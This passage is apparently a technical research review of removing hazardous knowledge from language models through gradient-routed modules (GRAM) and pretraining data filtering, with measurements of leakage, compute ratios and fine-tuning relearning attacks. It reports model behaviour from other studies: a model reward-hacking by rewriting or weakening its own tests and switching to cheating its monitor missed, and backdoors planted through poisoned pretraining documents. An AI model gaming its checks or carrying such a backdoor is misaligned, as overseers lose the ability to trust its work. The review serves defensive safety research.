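Doubling the forget data halves the leakage, although the ablated model's knowledge of the domain does not change. The table shows this for u = 0.2, with forget data measured in multiples of 1/k, the number of tokens from which an ordinary model learns 63% of the domain.

| Forget data | Knowledge left after localization | Knowledge left after filtering | Measured leakage |
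|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In this toy model, the 8.3-fold increase in Spanish text would lower leakage 8.3-fold between the smallest and largest models, even if localization worked no better in the largest. Only a steeper fall would suggest that localization had improved. Larger models also tend to learn more from each token, which raises k and so also lowers leakage for the same r.

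Real learning curves don't level off so neatly. If knowledge instead keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the shared parameters still end up with a sixth of it, the same increase in data would lower leakage about 5.8-fold, a weaker but still large effect.

The toy model also leaves out absorption in the narrow sense, because unlabelled tokens update both parts equally. If the shared parameters learned from these tokens at a fraction a of the block's speed, r would end at ua/(1 + ua). If a fell as models grew, that would be a real improvement in localization. Researchers could look for it by training models of different sizes on the same amount of forget data, and by varying the amount of forget data at one size. Shilov and colleagues changed model size and the amount of forget data together, as compute-optimal training requires, so their trend fits either explanation.

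The first row of the table is relevant to rare hazards. When there is very little forget data, the block never learns enough to take over the prediction of missed documents, and localization does no better than filtering. Neither the localized model nor the filtered one learns much. But frontier models learn a lot from little text, so a rare domain could still belong in a lower row.

### A small share of a large amount

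A developer cares less about the leaked share than about what the ablated model has learned in total. Consider a run on 18 trillion tokens, about the compute-optimal amount for 10²⁶ operations. If 0.25% of the text were virology, as in the experiments by Roland and colleagues, that would be 45 billion tokens, and a classifier that missed 4.5% of it would let through 2 billion. At a leakage of 0.0067,

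2,000,000,000 × 0.0067 ≈ 13,000,000

The ablated model would have as much virology knowledge as an ordinary model trained on 13 million tokens of virology text. That is a third of the virology text in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter run, and about 26 times the amount they give a simulated attacker for each domain. A frontier model would presumably also learn more from those tokens than a small model could.

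Leakage measured in a 64-million-parameter model may not apply to a frontier model. If leakage keeps falling in proportion to the amount of undiscovered data, the equivalent number of ordinary tokens stays at about a million. In the toy calculation, the ablated model keeps about 4% of the subject at this error rate, whatever the model's size. The practical difference between these estimates is large, and the published data aren't enough to choose between them.

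### Whether poisoning is a fair comparison

Experiments on data poisoning suggest that the absolute amount of poisoned data matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but otherwise write normally. Each document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens.

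The experiment covered 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them were trained on compute-optimal amounts of data. The rest, all at the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text.

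Shilov and colleagues cite this work to argue that filtering needs more accurate classifiers as models grow. If a model can learn a capability from a fixed number of missed documents, a classifier with a constant error rate will eventually miss that many. They contrast this with their own finding that leakage declines as models grow.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because it shows that more clean text doesn't cancel the effect of a small amount of unusual text, at least in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A low percentage of missed documents is therefore not reassuring by itself.

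Learning virology is very different, though. The 250 documents all teach the model to respond to one trigger with something it can already do. In a second experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, both of which it could already produce. Virology consists of many facts and methods, and missed papers can teach only those they contain. Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow set of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behavior takes more data. I would not treat 250 documents as an estimate of how much missed virology is dangerous.

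Nobody seems to have repeated the poisoning experiment in a localized model. It would be a hard case for absorption, because the trigger phrase would appear in none of the labelled documents and the block would have learned nothing relevant to it.

### Half the labels missing at 400 million parameters

Roland and colleagues' half-labelled experiment is the largest pretraining test of localization with missing labels. It used a 400-million-parameter model and the same four removable domains as their main experiments. By their usual proportions, each domain had about 20 million tokens. The unlabelled half included both general text and forget data. On unlabelled text, every module took part in the prediction and every parameter could update. The filtered model and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as general data.

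Roland and colleagues give these compute ratios, with all four domains removed:

| Method | General text | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The gap before fine-tuning is more impressive than it looks, because labelled forget data still reached the general parameters about half of the time. Those parameters therefore trained on more forget data than the filtered model did, yet they performed worse on it after ablation. This is good evidence that active modules reduce what the rest of the network learns, in a model much larger than any in which leakage has been measured. The result agrees in direction with the tree-story experiment, for which *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that localization with half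 of the labels raised the forget loss by about 0.5, against 0.3 for filtering.

Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per domain shrank the advantage from 0.25 to 0.09. The localized model did not necessarily have hidden knowledge, since a filtered model of the same size in the fully labelled series gained just as much from the same fine-tuning, going from 0.50 to 0.66. The half-labelled filtered model gained nothing, probably because it had already trained on about 10 million tokens from each domain. Still, an attacker with a small collection of papers could undo most of the benefit.

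The test also required a different architecture. In the main experiments, each module was a tenth as wide as an ordinary MLP and was added to a full-sized general MLP. For this test, Roland and colleagues shrank the general MLP to 95% of the ordinary width and each module to 1.25%, so that together they were as wide as an ordinary MLP. They found this necessary for good performance but do not explain why. The finding is a little surprising, given the forum post's warning that a block can be too small. Since they ran the test at only one model size, it doesn't show whether missing labels harm localization more or less as models grow.

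### When the classifier's errors have a pattern

In the Spanish experiment and the half-labelled test, labels were missing at random, so every unlabelled document had labelled ones like it. A real classifier might label journal articles on virology but miss laboratory protocols, patents or papers in Russian, which would leave the block with few labelled examples of the kinds of text the classifier misses.

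The toy calculation shows how an average can hide this. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of the forget data. If the errors are random, the shared parameters end up with 0.17 of the knowledge on every topic. If the classifier instead catches everything on four-fifths of the topics and nothing on the rest, u is 0 for the caught topics and 1 for the missed ones. The shared parameters then learn nothing about the caught topics and half of the knowledge on the missed ones, for an average of 0.10. This average is lower, but the missed topics may be the dangerous ones. The figure of half also assumes that the block learns the missed topics as fast as the general parameters do. If the block doesn't respond to them at all, the ablated model keeps all the knowledge on those topics, as a filtered model would.

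Ward and colleagues tested systematic errors, though during reinforcement learning fine-tuning. In their largest such experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing a short program and a test for it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting a rule from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor caught only the first kind of cheating. When the researchers penalized detected cheating, the model switched to deleting the rule, which it did in about 26% of its attempts. When they routed detected cheating into an adapter and then removed it, almost no cheating of any kind remained.

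That success is weak evidence about pretraining, because in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts. It had already found a form of cheating that earned reward, so it had no incentive to find others, and there was almost no undetected cheating to absorb. In pretraining, the missed virology papers are in the data regardless of what the model has learned.

Their experiments with a 135-million-parameter model are closer to the problem. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" to answers about color. The monitor never flagged "indeed". Across six such tasks, some models kept cheating undetected throughout training, but after ablation they cheated less than models trained with any other method tested. The adapter evidently learned something common to the detected and undetected forms. But "indeed" and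 "actually" are nearly interchangeable, and Ward and colleagues note that the method fails when what the adapter learns from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

No published pretraining experiment appears to have deliberately withheld the labels from one recognizable kind of forget document, at any model size. The closest is the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, in which localization beat filtering when the labels contained a real classifier's errors. Much of the biology the classifier missed was probably in articles on medicine and chemistry, where it would resemble the labelled biology fairly closely. Nobody knows how many biology tokens the classifier missed, so there is no leakage figure for that model.

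## Removal and relearning from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In their largest experiments, Roland and colleagues labeled every document correctly, so these runs don't address the problem of missed forget data. They trained models at seven sizes, the largest about 80 times as big as any in which Shilov and colleagues measured leakage. These runs test whether ablation still removes a domain from a larger model and how much of it an attacker can recover by fine-tuning.

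### How GRAM trains its modules

The method is called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM. Each MLP block keeps its ordinary neurons and gains a small group of extra ones, a module, for every domain that the developer may want to remove. In the 800-million-parameter model, the ordinary MLP has 6,400 neurons per layer and each module has 640. Their outputs add up:

output = general(x) + t₁ · module₁(x) + t₂ · module₂(x) + …

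Here x is the block's input, and t is 1 for a module that is on and 0 for one that is off, though it can also be set in between. As t for one module rose from 0 to 1, the model steadily got better at that module's domain, while its performance on general text stayed about the same.

Training uses two probabilities. The first, *auxiliary spread*, is the chance that a batch of forget data updates the general parameters as well as its own module. The second, *core robustness*, is the chance that a randomly chosen module takes part in predicting a batch of general text. In the experiments on real text these were 0.5 and 0.2, which gives four cases:

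| Batch | Takes part in the prediction | Learns from the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, half of the time | General parameters and virology module | Both |
| Virology, other half | General parameters and virology module | Virology module only |
| General text, 80% of the time | General parameters | General parameters |
| General text, 20% of the time | General parameters and one random module | General parameters |

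This is looser than Selective Gradient Masking, which never lets labelled forget data update the general parameters. Anthropic's plain-language article simplifies the rule and describes the general parameters as frozen on dual-use text.

Roland and colleagues tried other values of both probabilities in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with story topics as the removable domains. When forget data never updated the general parameters, the ablated model had a compute ratio of 0.69 on the removed topics. When it always did, the ratio was 0.89, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.97, so almost nothing had been permanently removed. But letting forget data update the general parameters also made the model better at the topics it was meant to keep, so the researchers chose a value in between.

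Core robustness has a similar trade-off. When it is 0, the general parameters never train with a module active, so switching one on makes the model worse at general text. When it is 1, they always train with one active and come to depend on it, so ablation makes the model worse instead.

The story model also gives some evidence on whether ablation removes a model's knowledge or merely damages the model. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the module for alien stories on, he finds a small glowing alien in his yard. With the module deleted, he sees tiny robots working in the fields, and the story continues fluently. A model trained without any alien stories also wrote about a robot. The ablated story model's output is much closer to that of the filtered model that turned an oak tree into Bob than to the broken sentences of the earlier ablated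 model, though this is a single example.

### Turning a loss into a compute ratio

Losses are hard to compare across domains and model sizes. Lowering the loss by 0.1 may take a few hundred steps early in training and many thousands later. The compute ratio therefore converts a loss into an amount of training.

For each domain, Roland and colleagues measured the loss of the full model, trained on everything, about 100 times during its run. They then fitted a curve to these measurements:

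L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the data. Solving for s gives the number of steps at which the curve reaches a loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A / ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

compute ratio = s(final loss of the restricted model) / s(final loss of the full model)

All steps at one model size cost about the same, so a ratio of steps is also a ratio of compute.

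A modest difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Suppose, using invented values, that α is 0.1, s₀ is 0, and the full model ends with a loss of 2.00 on cybersecurity papers. A restricted model with a loss of 2.18 then has a compute ratio of (2.00 / 2.18)¹⁰ ≈ 0.42. On average, it gives the right token a probability about 16% lower than the full model does.

The conversion depends heavily on how steep the curve is. With α at 0.05, the same two losses would give a ratio of 0.18. If larger models have flatter curves, the ratio could fall with size even when the gap in loss stays the same. Comparing two methods at one size is safer because both use the same curve.

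The ratio also corresponds only approximately to a point in the full model's run, because Roland and colleagues shrink the step size over the last 10% of training, which usually lowers the loss noticeably. A finished restricted model has had this benefit, which the full model lacks halfway through its run. To make systematic errors cancel, they also use the fitted curve to estimate the full model's number of steps from its final loss, instead of using the actual number. This should remove most of the bias, but "42% of the way through training" then means 42% along the fitted curve.

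The lowest and highest ratios are less reliable than those in the middle. A ratio of 0.07 depends on the first few measurements, when the loss is changing fastest, and any ratio above 1 requires extrapolating the curve past the end of the run. The curve also has no lower limit on loss, although no amount of training can remove all the unpredictability in real text.

Other researchers use similar terms for a different measurement. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compare a filtered model with unfiltered models of various sizes, each trained to completion, to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. They report a 30-fold slowdown on medical text when they filter whole documents at 1.8 billion parameters. That would correspond to a ratio of about 0.03, far below any in the GRAM series, but the domain and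 training text differ as well as the measurement. They deliberately chose a text collection rich in biomedical material, so their unfiltered model had much more medical text to learn from.

### Seven sizes with perfect labels

The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. In the 800-million-parameter run, 83% of the text was educational web text, 15% was code and 1% was general scientific papers. The general papers serve as a control because the researchers processed them in the same way as the virology papers, so a high loss on virology should reflect its content, not the layout of a scientific article.

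The removable domains were papers on virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity, and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stands in for specialized code. Together they equaled 1% of the general data at every model size, so each domain had about 2.4 million tokens in the smallest run and 249 million in the largest.

The labels are perfect only as records of where each document came from. A web page about viruses or computer security counts as general text, and both filtering and GRAM train on it normally. So even a perfectly filtered model in this series was probably trained on a good deal of text about the subjects that filtering was meant to remove.

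At each size, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a full model, a filtered model, and a filtered model with detachable adapters. They trained each model three times at sizes up to 800 million parameters, and once each at 2 billion and 5 billion. In all the restricted models, they kept virology and removed the other three domains. Their blog post on the work mistakenly describes virology as the removed domain, so people sometimes take the falling scores in this series as evidence about virology, though they provide none.

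The table gives the average compute ratio on the three removed domains. Lower values mean better removal.

| Parameters | GRAM | Filtering | Filtering plus adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.704 | 0.665 | 0.652 |
| 100 million | 0.599 | 0.581 | 0.565 |
| 200 million | 0.567 | 0.540 | 0.525 |
| 400 million | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.489 |
| 800 million | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.476 |
| 2 billion | 0.434 | 0.427 | 0.415 |
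| 5 billion | 0.420 | 0.419 | 0.410 |

All three columns fall by similar amounts, so routing explains little of the downward trend. The trend fits Roland and colleagues' suggestion that larger models get less of their improvement from general English and more from the specialized text itself. But the series can't isolate that cause, because the forget data grew about 100-fold along with the models.

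The series' new evidence on localization is the difference between the first two columns. GRAM's ratio is 0.039 higher than filtering's at 50 million parameters but only 0.001 higher at 5 billion. With perfect labels, the effect of ablation therefore gets closer to that of never training on the forget data as models grow, at least over this range.

That result is strong given that half of the forget batches updated the general parameters. In the 400-million-parameter model, the general parameters were trained on about 10 million tokens of each removed domain. The filtered model of the same size in the half-labelled test also trained on about 10 million unlabelled tokens per domain, but it ended with a ratio of 0.85, compared with 0.52 for GRAM. The averages cover slightly different sets of domains, but this can't account for such a large gap. The active module probably limited what the general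 parameters learned, as it does with unlabelled text.

One change in the software complicates the last row. Below 5 billion parameters, each GRAM update used batches of only one kind. At 5 billion, the researchers mixed several kinds in one update while keeping their gradients apart. The change affected the retained domain considerably, but in a check at 200 million parameters it moved the ratio on removed domains only from 0.70 to 0.69. (That check used other settings, so its values are not comparable with those in the table.)

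### Three very different domains in one average

The 800-million-parameter average of 0.49 combines one domain that GRAM removed almost completely with two that it did not.

| Domain | GRAM | Filtering plus adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp code | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Lisp has an unusual syntax, and the general data contains no labelled Lisp. Cybersecurity papers have much more in common with the web text, ordinary code and other papers that every model trained on. The dual-use skills that worry developers are probably more like cybersecurity than Lisp in this respect. Without Lisp, the average rises to 0.71.

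Virology was on in these models, but its score when removed can be estimated from another result. Roland and colleagues also averaged the 800-million-parameter scores over five configurations, one with no modules on and four with a single module on. GRAM's average on removed domains was 0.543. If a domain scores about the same whichever other module is on, this equals the plain average of the four domains, so

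virology ≈ 4 × 0.543 − (0.07 + 0.65 + 0.76) ≈ 0.69

The same calculation gives about 0.65 for filtering. Deleting the virology module left a model that predicted virology papers about as well as the full model did 69% of the way through its training, and filtering reduced this ability only slightly more.

Roland and colleagues appear to have published this breakdown only for the 800-million-parameter models. At 5 billion parameters, the average is 0.420, so the three scores must add up to 1.26. If Lisp scored between 0 and 0.07 there, nuclear physics and cybersecurity averaged between 0.60 and 0.63, down from 0.71 at 800 million. Removal of these two domains therefore seems to have improved between the two sizes, although the 5-billion-parameter figures come from a single run.

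Between 50 million and 800 million parameters, the sum of the three scores fell by 0.63. A drop in the Lisp score alone, from 0.70 to 0.07, could account for this. The steepest part of the published trend may therefore be very weak evidence about dual-use science.

Results in the story experiment were similarly uneven across topics. With all four modules off, the ratio was 0.61 for stories about deadlines, 0.69 for aliens, 0.85 for cultural traditions and 0.90 for bygone eras. Filtering gave 0.64, 0.69, 0.84 and 0.90 in the same order, so a model that has never trained on a story labelled "bygone eras" can still predict one nearly as well as a model that has. GRAM matches filtering on each topic, including those where filtering has almost no effect.

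High ratios can also understate how much specialized knowledge is gone, because they average over the whole text and most words in a technical paper are not technical. Roland and colleagues examined a sentence about latent herpes infection token by token. After ablation, the loss rose mainly on words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on grammar and everyday vocabulary. They chose their sentences as illustrations and did not compute a score for specialized terms, so it's hard to tell how much the ratios understate the removal.

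### Relative and absolute removal

The ratios above are relative to a full model of the same size, but they can be converted into a rough measure of absolute ability.

The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Its ablated model has a ratio of 0.42, which corresponds to

0.42 × 3 × 10²¹ ≈ 1.25 × 10²¹ operations

The entire 800-million-parameter run took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. By this measure, the restricted 5-billion-parameter model is as capable in the removed domains as a model given about 16 times that much ordinary training. The next table shows the same calculation for all seven sizes.

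| Parameters | Operations in a full run | GRAM ratio on removed domains | Operations that match the ablated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 0.704 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.599 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 200 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.567 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 400 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.517 | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 800 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.494 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.434 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
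| 5 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 0.420 | 1.25 × 10²¹ |

Each entry in the last column is at least about twice the compute used in the next smaller model's full training run. Removing the three domains therefore set a model back by less than one size in the series. The comparison is approximate because a large model partway through training is a little less efficient than a smaller model that has finished training with the same compute.

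Over the whole series, the relative score fell by 40% while the equivalent amount of training grew about 6,000-fold. For absolute ability to stay at the level of the smallest ablated model, the relative score at 5 billion parameters would have had to be about 0.00007. Filtering doesn't come close to that either.

Some of this growth is harmless. A restricted model gets better at predicting cybersecurity papers when it learns to write better English or follow a longer argument, and neither is a hacking skill. Average loss also doesn't separate knowledge of facts from the ability to reason. The relative measure is more informative if an attacker mainly lacks obscure facts that appear only in the forget data. But a larger restricted model is more dangerous than a smaller full one if the attacker mainly needs help reasoning about material they already have.

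Public descriptions of the method have tended to omit this distinction. In a press release, AE Studio (2026) quotes its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, saying that the released model "behaved as if it never learned that information". This is fair if he meant that the model behaved like one trained without the labelled documents, but such a model still knows a lot about the subject, and larger models know more.

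### An attack that stayed the same size

To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each restricted model on 512 passages from each removed domain, about 0.5 million tokens. They allowed up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the best result.

At 800 million parameters, they ran the same attack on MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens in the forget domain. Before the attack, MaxEnt seemed to remove more than GRAM, with average ratios of 0.46 and 0.54 across the five configurations. After the attack, the ratios were 0.91 for MaxEnt and 0.63 for GRAM. The test can therefore distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge, at least in a clear case.

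The results across the series look even more encouraging. The second column shows the attacker's sample as a share of each domain's pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Attacker's share | GRAM before | GRAM after | Filtering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 22% | 0.704 | 1.089 | 1.051 |
| 100 million | 10% | 0.599 | 0.987 | 0.945 |
| 200 million | 5% | 0.567 | 0.843 | 0.787 |
| 400 million | 2.6% | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.661 |
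| 800 million | 1.3% | 0.494 | 0.613 | 0.579 |
| 2 billion | 0.5% | 0.434 | 0.502 | 0.474 |
| 5 billion | 0.2% | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.449 |

After retraining, the smallest model was better at the removed domains than a model trained on everything, while the largest barely recovered. But the attacker's sample became about 100 times smaller relative to the original training data as the models grew, so recovery would probably have looked weaker in the larger models even if they were just as easy to retrain. Roland and colleagues say they expected the decline for this reason. Anthropic's summary, that bypassing the protection became "relatively more difficult and expensive" with scale, is stronger than an attack of fixed size can support.

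The same sample seems to have helped the attacker more in the larger models. The attack moved the 5-billion-parameter model from 0.420 to 0.448. The full model needed 2.8% of its training, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, to make the same improvement. Two hundred passes over the sample would take at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the full model needed at least 27 times as much compute as the attack. The corresponding ratio at 50 million parameters is 3.5. Part of this increase comes from the loss curve flattening, which makes small improvements late in training appear to need a lot of compute. Even so, the increase doesn't support the idea that relearning gets harder.

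An attacker would more likely care how much data full recovery of the capability takes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this for models pretrained on web text with medical documents filtered out. They fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted held-out papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A filtered model with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens. One with 1.03 billion parameters needed 0.10 million, although its pretraining had used nine times as much text. The fine-tuning data needed, as a share of pretraining text, therefore fell about 12-fold.

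Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of pretraining compute to recover. These two studies show the opposite trend from the GRAM series, mainly because they fix the attacker's goal rather than the budget.

Their small token counts don't transfer directly to GRAM. In the GRAM series, the 800-million-parameter model was still well short of full recovery after 0.5 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, so fine-tuning on PubMed probably taught the filtered model the style of biomedical papers as well as their content, and made it easier to match the unfiltered model. Roland and colleagues' full model had trained on papers from the same sources as the test, so its performance is harder to match.

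Measuring the tokens needed for recovery can also show real differences between methods. Glarou and Jaggi's method adds occasional training steps that push the model away from medical text. This raised the number of tokens an attacker needed to 0.39 million at 113 million parameters and 2.09 million at 1.03 billion, so the protection did grow with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text the larger model trained on.

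Between 100 million and 2 billion parameters, ablated GRAM models relearned slightly more than filtered ones. In the five-configuration average at 800 million, the attack raised GRAM's ratio by 0.09 and filtering's by 0.05, a difference larger than the variation between runs. Some recoverable knowledge evidently stays in the general parameters, as expected when half of the forget batches update them. The difference disappears at 5 billion parameters, but the researchers also changed the software at that size and had only one run, so the result may not mean that larger models keep less recoverable knowledge in their general parameters.

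*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that slow relearning does not necessarily mean a model lacks the knowledge, because rewriting an unfiltered model's parameters in another mathematical form can make the model similarly slow to fine-tune.

### Whether perfect labels leave routing anything to do

The adapters in the comparison use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. To add virology to the filtered model, the developer leaves a parameter matrix W as it is, trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W:

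W′ = W + BA

Deleting BA restores the original model exactly. The general parameters never trained on the forget data, so deletion is by construction as good as filtering that data out, at any model size. GRAM has to achieve the same separation while training on the domains together.

With perfect labels, the extra difficulty does not improve GRAM's removal. LoRA has a slightly lower ratio on the removed domains at every size, both before and after the relearning attack, but its general performance is also slightly lower, which may fully explain the difference. Both methods need only one long pretraining run to produce several configurations, and Roland and colleagues matched the adapters and modules in size.

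They also tested, at 100 million parameters, whether the shape of the removable part matters. They built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and trained ordinary MLP modules the way they had trained the adapters. The shape made little difference in either case, and the training procedure mattered more.

In an earlier abstract, Roland and colleagues reported that a version of the method, tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters, preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the final paper, the two perform similarly in the main experiments. The researchers now describe LoRA with a well-chosen mix of data as a strong competitor, but say their setting favors it because each domain has little data and the models see it only briefly. LoRA adapters might do worse with a domain that needs much longer training.

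GRAM's two remaining advantages are that its modules work together better when several are on at once and that it removes more when labels are missing. A developer with accurate labels who needs only one removable domain at a time could get the same removal from a filtered model and an adapter, without changing pretraining. For that developer, the close match between GRAM and filtering up to 5 billion parameters shows that routing is feasible but gives little reason to use it.

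## Data filtering in larger models as a reference point

In models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removes about as much of a capability as data filtering does when the labels are perfect. Filtering experiments on larger models are therefore a partial substitute for localization experiments that nobody has run. A well-filtered model shows roughly the most that localization could remove, and if filtering fails to remove a capability from a larger model, localization would presumably fail too.

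The argument could fail in two ways. First, the match may not hold beyond 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues established it only for average loss, on domains that together equaled 1% of the general data. Second, real filters make mistakes, so published filtering results fall short of what perfect labels would give. With the same faulty labels, localization might beat the filter, as it did when half of the labels were missing.

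Nor does the argument extend the evidence very far. The largest filtering study with published details used models of 6.9 billion parameters.

### Filtering biology at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mix with more scientific text. That is 80 tokens per parameter, four times the compute-optimal amount:

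6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

Each run therefore used nearly eight times as much compute as the largest localization run, but less than 1/4,000 as much as a frontier run of 10²⁶ operations.

The main filter used a list of 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", which a language model had extracted from the hazardous papers that accompany WMDP. The strong version discarded every document containing at least two terms, which removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the final mix. The weak version filtered the web documents the same way, but a small classifier could restore flagged documents in the final mix, which lowered the share removed from that mix to 5.0%.

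This is the filter that Shilov and colleagues said catches 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of 44%. Both figures should be read with caution. Most of the hazardous documents in the test were scientific papers, or lectures, exams and articles that a language model had written from them. The test also included 1,027 hazardous web documents, but the researchers had chosen these from documents the filter had already flagged, so it was very unlikely to miss them. Recall was 98.0% without the web documents and 98.2% with them, the increase expected if the filter caught all 1,027. It is unknown how much hazardous web text the filter missed.

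Precision on web text was probably well below 44%. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier on the flagged web documents at a threshold of 0.5, it confirmed only about one in nine. They give no precision or recall for the classifier itself.

The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
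|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP, hard to guess | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP, without seeing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The second row leaves out 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. For the third row, the researchers had the model score each answer separately and then compared the probabilities, so the model could not weigh the options against each other.

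When the answer options were not shown, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice questions that are hard to guess, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The project's plain-language summary, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, says the best filters bring WMDP scores close to random chance, but this is true only of the test without options. Still, these scores measure performance on questions about hazardous biology, while the localization studies have so far reported only loss.

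### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on two passes through the 24,453 papers in WMDP's hazardous collection, which include the papers its questions are based on. This took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, lost its effect after much less fine-tuning. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, though the filtered models learned no hazardous biology from the same articles.

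This attack was much larger than the one on GRAM, using about 150 million different tokens instead of 0.5 million on a model of similar size. It is good evidence that filtering can leave a model that takes real effort to retrain. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder for an attacker to get than compute, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

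An attacker who already has the relevant text doesn't need to fine-tune the model. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models did little better than chance when given only the questions, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from benefiting from the abstract, but it no longer worked once the researchers also fine-tuned them.

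Shilov and colleagues expect the same of localized models, whose general parameters still learn to read scientific English. EleutherAI points out that a company serving a filtered model could use this by giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use papers. That would partly substitute for a removable module without changing pretraining, at least for knowledge that a model can look up.

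Kyle O'Brien has since written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable. He wants developers of open-weight models to find ways to stop a model from reasoning about hazardous material in its prompt. Neither filtering nor localization is designed to do this.

### Filtering individual tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so their results can't show how the effect of filtering changes with scale. Rathi and Radford studied this in compute-optimal models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject.

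They filtered whole documents in some models and single tokens in others. For token filtering, a classifier marks medical words and phrases. The training program then ignores the model's loss on them and, in one version, also replaces them with a placeholder. An article on hydroponic farming can therefore lose a remark about foodborne illness and keep everything else. Only about 23% of their training documents contained no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens in documents flagged as medical were not medical.

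To measure the effect, they drew a curve through the medical losses of fully trained unfiltered models and looked up the compute that would match each filtered model:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of the matching unfiltered model

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for hidden tokens. Compute grows with the square of model size in compute-optimal training, so document filtering corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters and hidden tokens to one of about 22 million. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure apparently depends on extrapolating the curve well below the model sizes used to produce it.

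Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. Rathi and Radford describe this as a difference in slope. If C is compute, and medical loss falls as C^(−a) without filtering and as C^(−b) with it, where b is smaller than a, then

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)
compute of the matching unfiltered model ∝ C^(b/a)

Both quantities grow with C. If b were half of a, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the slowdown tenfold, but the unfiltered model that the filtered model matches would also have ten times as much compute. As in the GRAM series, the filtered model falls further behind the unfiltered one while still getting better at the subject.

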